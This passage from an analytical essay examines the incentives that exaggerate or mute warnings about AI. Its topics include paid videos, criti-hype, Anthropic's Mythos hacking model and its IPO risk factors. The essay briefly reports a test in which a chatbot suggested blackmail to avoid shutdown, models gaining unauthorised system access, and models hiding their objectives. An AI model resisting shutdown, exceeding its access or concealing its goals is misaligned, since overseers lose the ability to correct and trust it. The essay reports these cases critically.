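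Editors can also see what people read. Freethink's *Media has a blind spot when covering the AI panic* reports that an essay on "God-like AI" was the most-read story on the Financial Times website the day it appeared. Ryan Heath, then a journalist at Axios, told Freethink he was not surprised that "the negative scenario gets more clicks".

Speakers also learn from how audiences react. Jeffrey Ladish, who left Anthropic in 2022 and now runs a nonprofit that studies how AI can evade human control, told a room of video makers in Berkeley that the field's jargon means nothing to outsiders. The Philadelphia Inquirer reports that he does much better with strangers in bars and airports when he says "I think we might all die". That statement is hedged, and it isn't an exaggeration if Ladish believes it. But a speaker who finds that the bluntest version works best has a reason to keep using it, and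 the escalation that Andrew Ng describes could begin this way.

### How a 5% estimate loses its conditions

The most famous number in the debate, a 5% chance of an extremely bad result such as human extinction, is a conditional estimate. It was the median answer in both the 2023 survey and the one that Katja Grace and colleagues published in 2018. AI researchers answered both surveys on the assumption that machines would one day outperform people at every task.

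Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, summarise this estimate as a 5% probability that AI reaching human-level intelligence "could result in outcomes such as human extinction". They add that people now call it "p(doom)". The nickname omits both the condition that AI reaches human-level intelligence and the words "such as", so an editor who starts from it might easily write "AI has 5% chance of wiping out humanity, say experts".

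That headline would be wrong in three ways:

- It leaves out the assumption that such machines will exist. A researcher who thought this only 60% likely, and saw no danger otherwise, would have an overall estimate of 3%.
- It turns "extremely bad, such as extinction" into extinction alone.
- It makes a median sound like an agreement.

The first change, dropping the conditions, doesn't matter much here because most AI researchers expect such machines eventually, but it matters a great deal for Marcus Williams's conditional 70%. Restoring the conditions takes one extra sentence, which fits in most articles but few headlines.

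### Paying for videos

Some groups now pay for videos on other channels instead of waiting for journalists to cover them. ControlAI, a British AI safety organisation, got just over 8,000 views in total for the videos on its own YouTube channel in 2025 and 2026, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer. A single video that it paid another channel to make got 1.6 million, about 200 times as many, and an episode of the science show SciShow that it sponsored got 1.8 million.

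The Future of Life Institute, another AI safety nonprofit, has funded 30 such media projects and says it plans to spend $100,000 a month. That would be $1.2 million a year, less than a thousandth of what donors are expected to give to AI safety in 2026. The Frame Fellowship supports experienced video makers for eight weeks, on condition that 60% of what they post in that time is about AI's effects on society. Videos about jobs count, and the fellowship's terms don't require any particular conclusion.

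People who accept a group's money don't always agree with its views. Hank Green, whose SciShow took money from ControlAI, told the newspaper that he leans towards thinking "it's silly to think AI would kill us".

Audiences may create more pressure for strong claims than funders do. Drew Spartz, who makes videos about AI danger, described one about an Anthropic experiment in which a chatbot suggested it could use blackmail to avoid being shut down. The video flopped until Spartz found a detail deep in Anthropic's paper that let him replace "blackmail" with "murder" in the title. It then reached 10 million views. The new title had some basis in the paper, but it emphasized a detail the researchers had not led with, and a viewer who saw only the title would not know that it concerned an experiment.

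On the other side, The Philadelphia Inquirer describes well-funded super PACs (American political groups that can raise and spend unlimited sums) backed by Meta, OpenAI and allies of President Trump. These groups want fewer restrictions on AI and call their opponents "doomers". The newspaper doesn't report how much the industry pays individual creators, so its figures don't show which side pays more for videos. Companies can also pay creators to show off a product, an option campaigners lack. A cheerful chatbot demonstration is a promise about what the product can do, and it may reassure viewers without mentioning danger.

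Disclosure is easiest when the payment is for one video, as with Green's episode, which was openly sponsored. It is less clear what a creator should say after a fellowship ends, if she keeps making videos about a subject she was first paid to learn. American rules require people to disclose payment for endorsing a product, but a video arguing that AI is dangerous, or that regulation would be a mistake, may not endorse one. Viewers would still be better off if creators on both sides named their funders.

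### Does talk of extinction crowd out present harms?

Many critics say that talk of extinction distracts people from harms AI already causes, such as biased decisions and deepfake pornography. Hoes and Gilardi tested this in 2024 with three online experiments on 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Some participants read five headlines and their opening lines about AI as a threat to humanity. Others read about its present harms or its benefits, and a control group read nothing. All then rated the risks.

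The extinction headlines raised people's ratings of AI's ability to cause a catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. They did not reliably reduce concern about present harms. In the first experiment, that concern rose slightly. In the second, people who had read about extinction rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, as the critics would predict, but the result was borderline and did not recur in the third and largest experiment. In every group, people considered present harms more likely than extinction.

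This is good evidence against the simplest version of the complaint, but participants read a few headlines once, and the critics are worried about years of coverage. Rating scales also let participants report high concern about everything, while a minister has limited time and must choose which issues to address. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on how people relate to AI, accepts the result for individuals but describes the questions about funding and official agendas as still open.

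The limited evidence on those questions is mostly consistent. *Setting the AI Agenda* (2024) found that after ChatGPT's release, Swedish articles about short-term risks increased more than articles about long-term ones. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) concludes that the distraction claim is largely unsupported, because attention to immediate problems has held steady or grown.

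In May 2023, hundreds of AI scientists and executives signed a statement calling for the risk of extinction from AI to be treated as a global priority. President Biden's order on AI that October still covered bias, fraud, privacy and job losses. Britain's AI summit in November better supports critics who say such warnings draw attention away from present harms, since three of its four sessions on risk dealt with catastrophic dangers. The organisers said that other international bodies were already handling the other risks.

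Money for work on present harms also grew. The Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI, $570,000 over five years in 2021 and $1.33 million over three years in August 2023, an increase from about $114,000 to about $443,000 a year. No one can know whether these grants would have grown even faster without the talk of extinction. They are tiny compared with the sums going to AI safety, but a donor frightened of extinction would not necessarily have funded a campaign against bias instead.

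AlgorithmWatch's *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy* argues that AI companies' warnings helped them win over politicians and weaken the European Union's AI Act. Such lobbying could distract a few officials while the public stayed as worried about bias as before, so none of the evidence above would detect it. Testing the argument would require comparing drafts of the law with records of who met whom.

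Merve Hickok, who runs a nonprofit that promotes fairness and accountability in AI, told The Philadelphia Inquirer that the money pouring into the opposing camps has polarised the field. As a result, she said, policymakers now either embrace AI safety or push back against it, while civil rights need attention.

Critics of exaggeration also compete for attention, so they too are rewarded for strong statements. Jones accuses the labs of criti-hype, alarm that spreads inflated claims about a technology, on a page that asks readers to donate and join a march. He writes that there is no evidence of AI improving itself, although AI was by then writing most of the code at the leading labs. It would have been more accurate, but less interesting to readers, to say that the evidence is incomplete and the labs should publish more of it.

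There was demand for debunking claims about AI well before the extinction stories. Vicsek and colleagues studied a year of coverage that ended five months before ChatGPT appeared. The three American newspapers in their study expressed disappointment with AI considerably more often than they made grand promises about it.

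## When an AI company's warnings also sell its product

Lee Vinsel, who studies science, technology and society at Virginia Tech, coined the word "criti-hype" in a 2021 essay, *You're Doing It Wrong*, for criticism that accepts a technology's inflated claims and turns them from promises into threats. For example, a start-up announces that its software will change everything, and a critic agrees but warns that the results will be terrible, though neither has checked whether the software works.

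Belshaw's *Criti-hype, a term I find both absurd and ugly-cute, like a pug* connects the idea with the writer Cory Doctorow's complaint about Meta, Facebook's owner. Doctorow thinks Mark Zuckerberg has been selling investors a "mind-control ray", meaning advertising technology that people can't resist. If the technology doesn't work that well, a critic who warns that Facebook controls our minds is giving Zuckerberg free publicity.

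Vinsel mostly criticized academics and journalists, who may repeat a company's claims because they believe them. A later Vice episode about whether AI will kill us all featured his idea and suggested that people say such things "when they're selling something". This accusation is more serious, because a company that exaggerates its own product's dangers would be creating the hype rather than believing it.

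### The marketing argument

People who call AI companies' warnings marketing rarely spell out their reasoning. It seems to go like this:

1. A warning that an AI system is dangerous implies that it is powerful.
2. Looking powerful brings a company customers, investors or influence over the rules.
3. The company knows this.
4. So the company's warnings are stronger than its beliefs.

How powerful a warning makes a product seem depends on the danger it describes. If a company announces that its new model can break into most computers, customers will conclude that the model is very good at programming. If the company announces that AI might kill everyone within ten years, customers learn little about this year's product, and the warning applies equally to rivals' models. Some warnings make a product look worse. According to Mills's account of the prospectus, Anthropic told investors that AI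 models, including its own, had behaved in ways resembling blackmail. It also disclosed that four of its models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during security tests.

The evidence that fear of AI brings in money is mixed. *Anthropic is all in on 'AI safety'* (Kahn, 2025) reports that customers in finance and health care pushed Salesforce, a business software company, to work more closely with Anthropic because they thought its Claude models were more secure than rivals'. But these customers wanted protection from risks such as leaked secrets, which a company can offer without warning that AI might cause a disaster. Many businesses also chose Claude because it was unusually good at writing code.

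Fear might still help sales indirectly, as news of burglaries helps to sell locks. A company could gain by persuading people that AI is dangerous and that the company is the most careful developer. But frightened customers might put off buying any AI, and warnings can annoy business partners. Kahn describes a clash between Dario Amodei and Marc Benioff, the head of Salesforce, over Amodei's predictions of job losses.

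Other companies have raised large sums without warning about extinction. Arthur Mensch, who runs the French lab Mistral, has compared talk of superhuman AI to religion, and investors put €1.7 billion into Mistral in September 2025. Yann LeCun called fears of an AI takeover ridiculous while he was Meta's chief AI scientist. If frightening people were clearly the best way to sell AI, these companies would probably do it too.

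Anthropic's leaders know that safety helps sales. Amodei told Kahn that the company had found "synergies" between its safety research and building models that businesses want. He was talking about trust and reliability, not about frightening people into buying. Still, OpenAI's founders chose their public words with recruits in mind, so executives probably think, at least sometimes, about how a warning will sound to customers.

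A company can profit from a warning it sincerely believes, so the profit alone doesn't show that the warning is insincere. Several leaders of AI companies warned about AI before they had anything to sell. In February 2015, ten months before he and his co-founders launched OpenAI, Sam Altman wrote that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence.

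Some people may build AI because they fear it, though critics often reply that anyone who believed the warnings would refuse to. Goedecke, who has spent his adult life on the fringes of the community that worries about AI, describes a view that would explain why. On this view, a well-designed AI would be something like a god and a badly designed one something like a devil, so a researcher who thinks she can build the good one should work around the clock to do so before somebody else builds the bad one. This may be a terrible reason to build AI, but the people who accept it are sincerely afraid.

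The warnings of September 2026 also came at an awkward time for a marketing campaign. Companies preparing to list usually say little in public, because American law restricts early promotion of their shares. In June, Anthropic announced in a few dry sentences that it had confidentially submitted a draft registration statement. Then Jacob Coxon resigned with his public warning, and Evan Hubinger agreed that AI could kill everyone. Fortune (2026) found the exchange alarming but wanted "more information, and receipts". Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* (2026) called the possible end of civilisation "a doozy of a risk factor" and asked how Anthropic's lawyers would word it. Those lawyers probably did not welcome the attention, though the company may have.

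### The 2023 extinction statement

An early case for the marketing argument is the 22-word statement on extinction risk from AI that the Center for AI Safety published in May 2023. It put the risk alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The signatories included the heads of three leading labs: Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, and Amodei.

A joint statement is a poor advertisement for any one lab. A customer impressed by OpenAI's warning could just as easily have bought from Google. The statement didn't mention any product, and many of the people who signed it were academics with nothing to sell. Geoffrey Hinton signed shortly after leaving Google. He said he left partly to speak freely about the dangers.

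The statement may have helped the whole industry, though, by making its products seem more important. Politicians have more reason to meet an executive whose technology might end the world than one whose technology poses no such risk. Signatories would benefit from this whether or not they were sincere.

The executives' requests to politicians are more informative. Two weeks before the statement, Altman had told a US Senate committee that the government should license the most powerful AI models. In June, Time reported that OpenAI had lobbied European officials to weaken parts of the European Union's AI Act that would have applied to its own products. Someone can fear extinction and still think a particular law is badly written, but a lab that calls for regulation while resisting specific rules gets credit for responsibility while giving up little.

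### Rules that burden rivals

In the regulatory version of the argument, the company benefits by frightening lawmakers into passing rules that hurt its competitors more than itself, even if its warnings don't impress customers.

Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, gave a talk comparing AI models to mysterious and sometimes frightening creatures. Kahn reports that in October 2025 the White House adviser David Sacks called the talk a cynical attempt at "regulatory capture", in which a company exaggerates threats to win rules that it is best placed to follow. Sacks also blamed Anthropic for a wave of state laws that he thought were harming start-ups.

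Amodei replied in a public statement a week later. He said that start-ups were among Anthropic's most important customers, so the company would gain nothing by harming them. He also pointed out that the main duties in the California law Anthropic had supported applied only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. The law requires those developers to disclose how they are trying to prevent catastrophes.

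The exemption is a good answer to the complaint about start-ups, but it doesn't protect a company just big enough for the law to cover. Suppose that complying costs $5 million a year. That would be 1% of revenue for a developer earning $500 million, but only 0.05% for Anthropic, whose sales Kahn put at close to $10 billion a year by the end of 2025. Anthropic was also already publishing safety policies, so the law required less change from it than from a lab that had never published any. But OpenAI and Google, its main rivals, could afford the cost just as easily, and 1% of revenue is unlikely to drive a developer out of business.

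Restrictions on selling AI chips to China would give Anthropic a commercial advantage, because Chinese labs that have released strong coding models for free would find it harder to compete with fewer chips. Anthropic supports these restrictions, which has brought it into conflict with Jensen Huang, whose company, Nvidia, sells the chips. Anthropic may well be right that the restrictions make the world safer, but that claim needs better evidence than Anthropic's word. Huang's claims about the restrictions call for the same caution, since his company also has money at stake.

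If Anthropic was trying to win over the federal government, it has done badly. Amodei missed a White House dinner for technology leaders in September 2025 and wasn't among the executives who joined President Trump's state visit to Britain. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that in February 2026 Trump said he had told federal agencies to stop using the company's technology. The immediate cause was Anthropic's refusal to let the military use its models for all lawful purposes, including domestic mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, so the order wasn't simply a punishment for warning people about AI.

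Anthropic itself has told investors that its views on safety could lead to "heightened scrutiny, political backlash, or disproportionate regulatory action", as quoted in *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety* (Stanciuc, 2026). Sacks could reply that a cynical strategy can fail, or that this one was aimed at state governments. But Anthropic kept giving its warnings even though, by late 2025, it could see that they were hurting it in Washington.

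### Claude Mythos Preview

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that it considered too good at hacking to release to everyone. According to the summary of the announcement in CSIS's *Beyond Autonomous Attacks*, the model had on its own found and exploited zero-day vulnerabilities (flaws that a program's makers don't yet know about) in every major operating system and web browser. It had also combined several flaws into a single attack.

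According to Insurance Journal's *Fears of Unfettered Hacking Spurred by Anthropic’s Mythos AI Model Overstated* (2026), Anthropic said that Mythos had found thousands of flaws and that the consequences could be severe if such abilities spread. Axios' *Tapping the powers of Mythos-like models still requires human intervention* (2026) gives a different figure, "tens of thousands of bugs".

Anthropic gave a few large technology companies and other selected organisations access to the model through its Project Glasswing programme, so that they could repair their software before attackers had a similar tool. In *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*, the AI policy think tank IAPS urged governments to treat the model as an urgent national security risk. Officials in several countries met banks to discuss it, and by early May the White House was considering rules on releasing new models.

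Altman called the launch "fear-based marketing". He had an interest in saying so, since OpenAI was competing for the same customers. He had also signed the extinction statement, and OpenAI had faced a similar accusation when it withheld GPT-2 in 2019.

The warning about Mythos is the best example of one that increased demand. Axios reported that major companies and governments were clamouring for Mythos and OpenAI's equivalent, GPT-5.5-Cyber, because they wanted to know what attackers would soon be able to do. But Anthropic did not profit fully from that demand, because it made most customers wait for the model. On 9 June it launched Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class for general use, with safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model.

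A two-month delay is about what one would expect if Anthropic wanted to give companies a head start on repairs, but it would also suit an advertising campaign. Anthropic may also have had a practical reason to limit access, since it later admitted in its prospectus that it had underestimated how much computing power it would need. The delay is therefore weak evidence about motive, and asking whether the claims were true is more useful.

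### What the tests found

Soon after the announcement, the AI Security Institute, a British government body, tested Mythos on *capture-the-flag* tasks, in which the solver has to break into a system to find a hidden piece of text. According to *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* (2026), Mythos succeeded at 73% of the expert-level tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025.

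The AI Security Institute also built a simulated company network that takes 32 steps to take over, from initial reconnaissance to full control. It estimated that a person would need 20 hours. Mythos completed the attack in three of ten attempts and averaged 22 steps, while the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, also from Anthropic, averaged 16. The institute called this "a step up" in a field that was already improving rapidly.

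In May the institute tested a newer version. *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026) reports that this version completed the same attack in six of ten attempts, and a second simulation that no model had solved before in three of ten. The rise from three to six could easily be luck. A model that succeeds 45% of the time would have three or fewer successes in ten attempts about a quarter of the time, and six or more about as often. The first success on the second simulation is better evidence of improvement.

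Other models were improving quickly too. In November 2025 the institute estimated that AI's hacking abilities were doubling every eight months, or almost tripling each year. By February it had shortened the doubling time to 4.7 months, which would mean an almost sixfold increase in a year. Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then "substantially exceeded" even the faster trend, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*. It was unclear whether this was a new trend or a single jump.

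In June, Chauvin, Barry and colleagues (2026) reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* for Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. They distinguished finding a flaw from writing an exploit, the program that uses the flaw to break in. They concluded that the jump in writing exploits was real and large, with Mythos about seven months ahead of the trend and well past GPT-5.5.

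They were much less sure about finding flaws. The organisations in Project Glasswing reported many more flaws than before, but they also spent much more on looking for them. If a company used to find 10 flaws a year by spending $100,000, and now finds 100 by spending $1 million with Mythos, the cost per flaw is the same and the new model may have added nothing. Measuring the model's contribution would require spending the same amount with an older model on the same software.

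Many security experts had been calmer than the governments from the start. A month after the announcement, Insurance Journal reported that early fears looked overstated. Axios found that the models still worked best when people directed them and checked the results. It also cited outside tests in which GPT-5.5-Cyber matched Mythos at finding bugs and writing exploits. That result is hard to reconcile with the lead Epoch AI found for Mythos on exploits, though GPT-5.5-Cyber may have been better at hacking than the ordinary GPT-5.5.

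| Claim about Mythos | Evidence by June 2026 | Did it hold up? |
|---|---|---|
| It writes exploits much better than earlier models | about seven months ahead of the trend (Chauvin and colleagues) | yes |
| It can carry out a long attack by itself | full takeover of a simulated network in 3 of 10 attempts, later 6 of 10 (AI Security Institute) | yes, in simulations |
| It is a leap in finding flaws | many more flaws reported, but much more money spent on searching (Chauvin and colleagues) | unclear |
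| Its abilities would do severe damage if they spread | Anthropic restricted the release, so nobody saw what an unrestricted one would have done | unclear |

A reader could accept all of this and still think the danger was serious. In *Claude Mythos #3*, Mowshowitz argued that Mythos fit the existing trend, given its size and the time since earlier models, but that AI had now become good enough at hacking to be "quite scary".

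Uren (2026) thought the argument over hype no longer mattered much, as the title *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* suggests. That week, the cybersecurity agencies of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, which make up the Five Eyes intelligence alliance, had warned that AI was making attacks faster and more sophisticated. In Uren's reading, the agencies had concluded that nobody could keep these abilities from attackers any longer. If free, downloadable models will soon have the same abilities, it makes little difference to a hospital with old software whether Anthropic was two months ahead or seven.

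80,000 Hours repeated the warning in an alarmed video a few days after the announcement. In *Have Mythos' cyber capabilities been overstated?*, a later reply to critics, the organisation's Rob Wiblin said he was "50/50" on whether he and others had overstated Mythos's abilities. That seems about right for Mythos's ability to find flaws, but too sceptical about its ability to write exploits.

### What Anthropic told investors

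Six months after announcing Mythos, Anthropic had to describe its dangers to prospective investors. On the cover of its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which contains its prospectus, the company gives its purpose as "the responsible development and maintenance of advanced AI" for humanity's long-term benefit. It calls its legal structure consistent with its "commitment to artificial intelligence ('AI') safety and responsibility". These statements appear before any revenue figures.

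*Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* (Ortutay, 2026) compares the about 94 pages of risk factors in Anthropic's filing with the 38 pages in the filing of SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket and AI company. Mills counts 69,800 words for Anthropic and 15,600 for Meta. But length is a poor measure of alarm. Quantinuum, which makes quantum computers, used 50,400 words, and few people expect quantum computers to cause human extinction.

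The content is more unusual. Anthropic writes that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" and acknowledges that people inside the company share this concern. Nolan picks out several other admissions:

- AI systems could "take harmful actions independently and at scale without human intervention".
- Claude does a growing share of Anthropic's own safety research, so a model with the wrong goals could undermine that research.
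- Models have become better at hiding their objectives, which may make it harder for Anthropic to measure how safe they are.
- A catastrophe could be so expensive that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover it.

Anthropic also uses the danger as a reason to invest. In a letter to prospective shareholders, the founders write that they started the company largely "to help the world realize AI's benefits and avoid its dangers". Ortutay observes that AI's enormous risk, combined with its potential, is in some ways Anthropic's main selling point, because the company courts business customers by presenting itself as the responsible developer. *The MisAnthropic Statement* accuses Anthropic of using AI's danger to sell its product in this way.

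The company's message varies with the audience:

| Audience | What Anthropic or its chief executive emphasised | Source |
|---|---|---|
| The general public | humanity is about to receive "almost unimaginable power" and may not be mature enough for it | Amodei |
| Business customers | trust and reliability | Kahn |
| Investors, in the sales pitch | AI is "one of the largest opportunities in history" to improve how people live and work | CBS News |
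| Investors, in the risk factors | AI may pose existential risks, and an incident could damage the business | Ortutay |

Amodei gives the public version of the warning in *The Adolescence of Technology*, and CBS News reports the sales pitch in *Anthropic files for IPO, touting AI's ability to "improve how humans live"*. Like Anthropic's job advertisements, these statements are consistent with each other but one-sided.

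The risk factors that Ortutay quotes differ in tone from Amodei's warnings, even on the same subject. In September, Amodei warned that within six to twelve months AI might be able to lead a swarm of agents that could take over the entire internet. The risk factors contain no date or probability, and they typically end with the statement that the harm "could adversely affect our business".

### Why a prospectus both lists and softens danger

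Securities law makes it safer for a company to disclose a risk than to omit it, because shareholders who lose money on an undisclosed risk can sue. If a risk had a 1% chance of happening and the company would then owe $5 billion in damages for not disclosing it, the omission would have an expected cost of $50 million, while disclosing the risk would take a lawyer one afternoon.

Extinction would leave nobody to sue, so the legal danger comes from smaller disasters, such as a cyberattack by a rogue model, and from what the company's own staff have said. Before the filing appeared, The State of AI pointed out that if Anthropic played down the risk, Hubinger, the head of its alignment science team, would be on record contradicting the prospectus. His public estimate may therefore have made it harder for the lawyers to leave extinction out of the filing.

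At the same time, Anthropic wanted people to pay a high price for its shares, which gave it a reason to make the dangers sound manageable. Playing down a danger should help the share price most when the danger would hurt Anthropic in particular. If a share and a government bond are each worth $100, a 10% chance that AI kills everyone lowers the average value of both to $90, so the share is still as good a purchase as the bond. If there is instead a 10% chance that the government bans Anthropic's models and the shares become worthless, the share is worth $90 on average and the bond is still worth $100.

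An investor who cares only about money can therefore almost ignore extinction, but has to worry about regulation, lawsuits and angry customers. The State of AI predicted that the filing would recast talk of catastrophe as risks of this kind, and the passages in Ortutay's article mostly match that prediction. Anthropic warns, for example, that a serious accident involving any company's AI could bring "sweeping regulatory responses" that hurt Anthropic's business.

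Investors seem to have read the prospectus the same way. *Inside Anthropic's massive — and wild — IPO prospectus* (Fried, 2026) describes them weighing the company's rapid growth and nearly 2,000 customers who each pay at least $1 million a year against $637 billion of computing commitments and no guarantee that customers will stay. None of the investors and analysts Fried quotes mentions extinction as a reason to buy or avoid the shares.

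### Candid or evasive?

Mills, at Axios, called the risk factors "an unusually candid warning" and the wildest in the history of stock market listings. Two days later, Mowshowitz (2026) concluded instead, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, that the company is "downplaying the danger quite a lot" and also understating how much it would sacrifice for safety. He complained that Anthropic mentions existential risk only briefly and in the passive voice, and treats most problems of controlling AI as ordinary technical ones. In his view, the company wants credit for a grand mission while sounding as much as possible like a normal business.

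Mills and Mowshowitz disagree partly because they make different comparisons. Mills compares Anthropic with other companies going public, almost none of which have suggested that their products might end humanity. Mowshowitz compares the prospectus with what Anthropic's own people say elsewhere. Nolan reports that Amodei puts the chance that AI destroys humanity at 10% to 25%. Someone who believed that and was writing freely would probably not describe the danger as something that "could adversely affect our business".

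Mowshowitz's comparison is the better test of whether the prospectus reflects what the company's leaders believe. He is a little harsh, because the conventions of a prospectus make everything sound dull, and Anthropic did volunteer embarrassing details about blackmail and concealment. Chakravorti instead objects that no prospectus, however frank, could adequately describe the risks to the public, and he argues that AI companies need a second document to do so.

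Anthropic's plan to use AI to build better AI gives investors who believe it can succeed a reason to buy the shares and also a reason to be frightened. Mowshowitz reads "closing the loop" in this way as the core of the business plan, and says the company expects to lose to its rivals if it fails to do so. In the risk factors, Anthropic warns that the same process could carry AI "beyond our ability to evaluate and safeguard new models".

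In its pitch to investors, Anthropic led with opportunity, put possible catastrophes in a legally required section, and described them more mildly than its chief executive does in public. This suggests that the company did not think fear was the best way to sell shares.

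## Pressures to play danger down or keep quiet

For most of AI's history, researchers had more reason to fear that talking about danger would lose them funding than to hope it would attract any. Hardly any donors funded AI safety, and governments had cut AI funding sharply in the 1970s, when the Lighthill report appeared, and again in the late 1980s. Those cuts followed disappointment rather than fear, but researchers who had lived through them could easily worry that frightening the public would lead to more cuts.

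### The fear of another AI winter

In June 2015 the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank that promotes new technology and is partly funded by technology companies, held a debate on whether superintelligent computers threatened humanity. The speakers included ITIF's president, Robert Atkinson, and Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist who co-wrote the standard AI textbook. The following January ITIF gave its annual Luddite Award to the "alarmists" who had warned about AI, including Elon Musk and Stephen Hawking. Atkinson said talk of doomsday would scare politicians and the public and weaken their support for research.

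Atkinson thought the fears were a myth, so he wasn't asking anyone to hide a danger he believed in. But his point about funding could be right even if the danger were real. A researcher who privately shared Russell's worry might still have kept quiet to protect colleagues and students.

Stuart Russell has met AI researchers who would rather not discuss the dangers of AI. *AI Risk Skepticism* (Yampolskiy, 2021) quotes his description of how technical audiences react when they first hear about the risk. Some deny it, while others accept that the problems are real but find reasons to leave them alone, one being that "it's best not to mention them at all". In his 2019 book *Human Compatible*, Russell replies that a field that neglects its risks can also lose its benefits, as nuclear power did after Chernobyl.

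Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, gives a more direct example. In 2016 he and Federico Pistono published a paper on how someone might deliberately build a malicious AI. Senior researchers contacted them, worried that such a paper could harm the development and funding of AI research. Yampolskiy doesn't say how many did so or who they were, and he has an interest in telling the story. Still, their reported worry is what one would expect if fear for funding was keeping people quiet, though it is hard to know how many similar papers were never written.

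The field's professional body also favoured reassuring the public. In 2009 a panel of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence considered whether people might lose control of intelligent machines. Yampolskiy quotes its interim report, which was sceptical and suggested telling outsiders about "the low likelihood of the radical outcomes" and the promise of AI. The panel's members worked in a field that would benefit if the public agreed with them, though AI was unimpressive in 2009, so they may have been giving their honest opinion.

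Atkinson's forecast has been wrong so far. Warnings became much louder after 2022, yet investors put more money into AI than ever before. A researcher in 2026 has less reason to fear that talk of danger will end AI funding, and more reason to fear that it will lead to strict regulation.

### Livelihoods and university money

Yampolskiy argues that people who build AI are badly placed to judge its dangers. Their careers, grants and stock options depend on developing it freely, so he says they will find it hard to accept that it might be unsafe or need outside review. He compares them to tobacco companies, which assured the public for years that cigarettes were safe. He also admits his own bias, since he would benefit if AI safety research flourished.

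The conflict of interest is real, but the comparison with tobacco goes too far. Tobacco companies had research showing that their product killed people, while AI developers in 2021 had no comparable evidence about extinction. Yampolskiy also writes that an intelligent person could hardly study the best literature on AI risk and remain unconvinced. This implies that any remaining sceptic is ignorant or biased, which makes his theory nearly impossible to refute.

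His argument would explain why an engineer might prefer not to think about extinction, but it doesn't easily explain why Anthropic's leaders keep bringing it up. According to Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026), Samuel Marks, who leads research at the company on supervising AI systems, wrote in September 2026 that more senior employees tend to be more concerned. Senior staff usually hold the most shares, so if shares made people complacent, one would expect them to be less concerned. But the pattern could come from selection if the company's earliest recruits were also the most worried.

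Many university researchers also take money from technology companies, though they are supposed to be more independent. In *The Grey Hoodie Project*, Abdalla and Abdalla (2021) looked at 135 computer science professors who worked on AI at Stanford, MIT, Berkeley and the University of Toronto. Of the 83 whose funding they could determine, 48 (58%) had received grants or similar support from one of 14 large technology companies. The share was also 58% among 33 professors who worked on AI ethics. If past jobs, internships and the like also count, 32 of those 33 had some financial tie to the industry.

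The 58% figure is less certain because it leaves out 52 professors. If none of them had taken company money, the true share would be 36%, and if all of them had, it would be 74%. Professors at four elite universities also probably attract more company money than most professors do.

Abdalla and Abdalla did not test whether the funded professors said anything different from the others. They argue by analogy with the tobacco industry, which paid academics partly to look responsible and partly to influence what those academics studied. The drug trials suggest that company money can have such effects, but it is less obvious which way the money would push a professor's opinion about the risk of extinction from AI. OpenAI was one of the 14 companies, and its leaders have both warned about AI and promoted it. I expect company money to have more effect on research about a product's present faults,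 such as bias or invasions of privacy, because those findings could embarrass a particular funder.

### Erring on the side of least drama

Scientists can also understate a danger without any financial incentive, because they don't want to sound hysterical. In *Climate change prediction*, Brysse, Oreskes and colleagues (2013) call this "erring on the side of least drama". They argue that scientists value restraint and scepticism so highly that they demand more evidence for an alarming conclusion than for a mild one.

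In 2001 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses the science for governments, gave a best estimate that implied sea level would rise by less than 2 millimetres a year. Satellites measured a rise of about 3.3 millimetres a year between 1993 and 2006. The panel's 2007 report left a possible acceleration in the ice sheets' flow out of its main sea-level range because scientists could not agree on how to model it. Omitting an effect because nobody can estimate it amounts to treating it as zero, even though the omission looks cautious.

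Climate scientists didn't understate everything. Temperatures rose roughly as they predicted, and the IPCC's 2007 report notoriously exaggerated how soon Himalayan glaciers could disappear, giving a date of 2035. Brysse and colleagues had to choose which predictions to examine, and other researchers might have picked a less one-sided set. But their examples make it hard to argue that scientists who study a danger for a living always exaggerate it.

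AI researchers have had similar reasons to avoid dramatic claims about danger. Yampolskiy collected the names that critics had called people who worry about AI, including "fearmongers", "megalomaniacal" and "AI weenies". A young researcher who needed a reference from one of those critics had good reason not to raise the subject. The pressure has probably weakened since 2023, when hundreds of scientists signed the statement on extinction risk, and researchers at some AI safety organisations may now find it embarrassing to sound calm.

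### What OpenAI's leavers had to sign

In May 2024 Vox reported that OpenAI had been asking departing employees to sign an agreement never to criticise the company or mention that the agreement existed. Employees who refused risked losing equity they had already earned, which for many was worth far more than their salaries.

When departing employees sign an agreement not to criticize the company, outsiders can't tell from their silence whether they have concerns. Suppose ten people leave, six of whom think the company is reckless, and all ten sign. Outsiders hear no complaints and may conclude that everyone left happy.

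Sam Altman said that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity, that he hadn't known about the provision and that he was embarrassed by it. Vox then published company documents with his signature that gave OpenAI powers over departing employees' equity. Within a week, OpenAI told former staff that it would not cancel their equity and released most of them from their promise not to criticise it. OpenAI may well never have carried out the threat, as Altman said, but a threat can keep people quiet even if it is never carried out.

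Like OpenAI, Anthropic had included promises not to criticise the company in some of its severance agreements, as its co-founder Sam McCandlish acknowledged that July. He said that people who had signed them could say so, and that Anthropic would not enforce the promises against anyone raising safety concerns.
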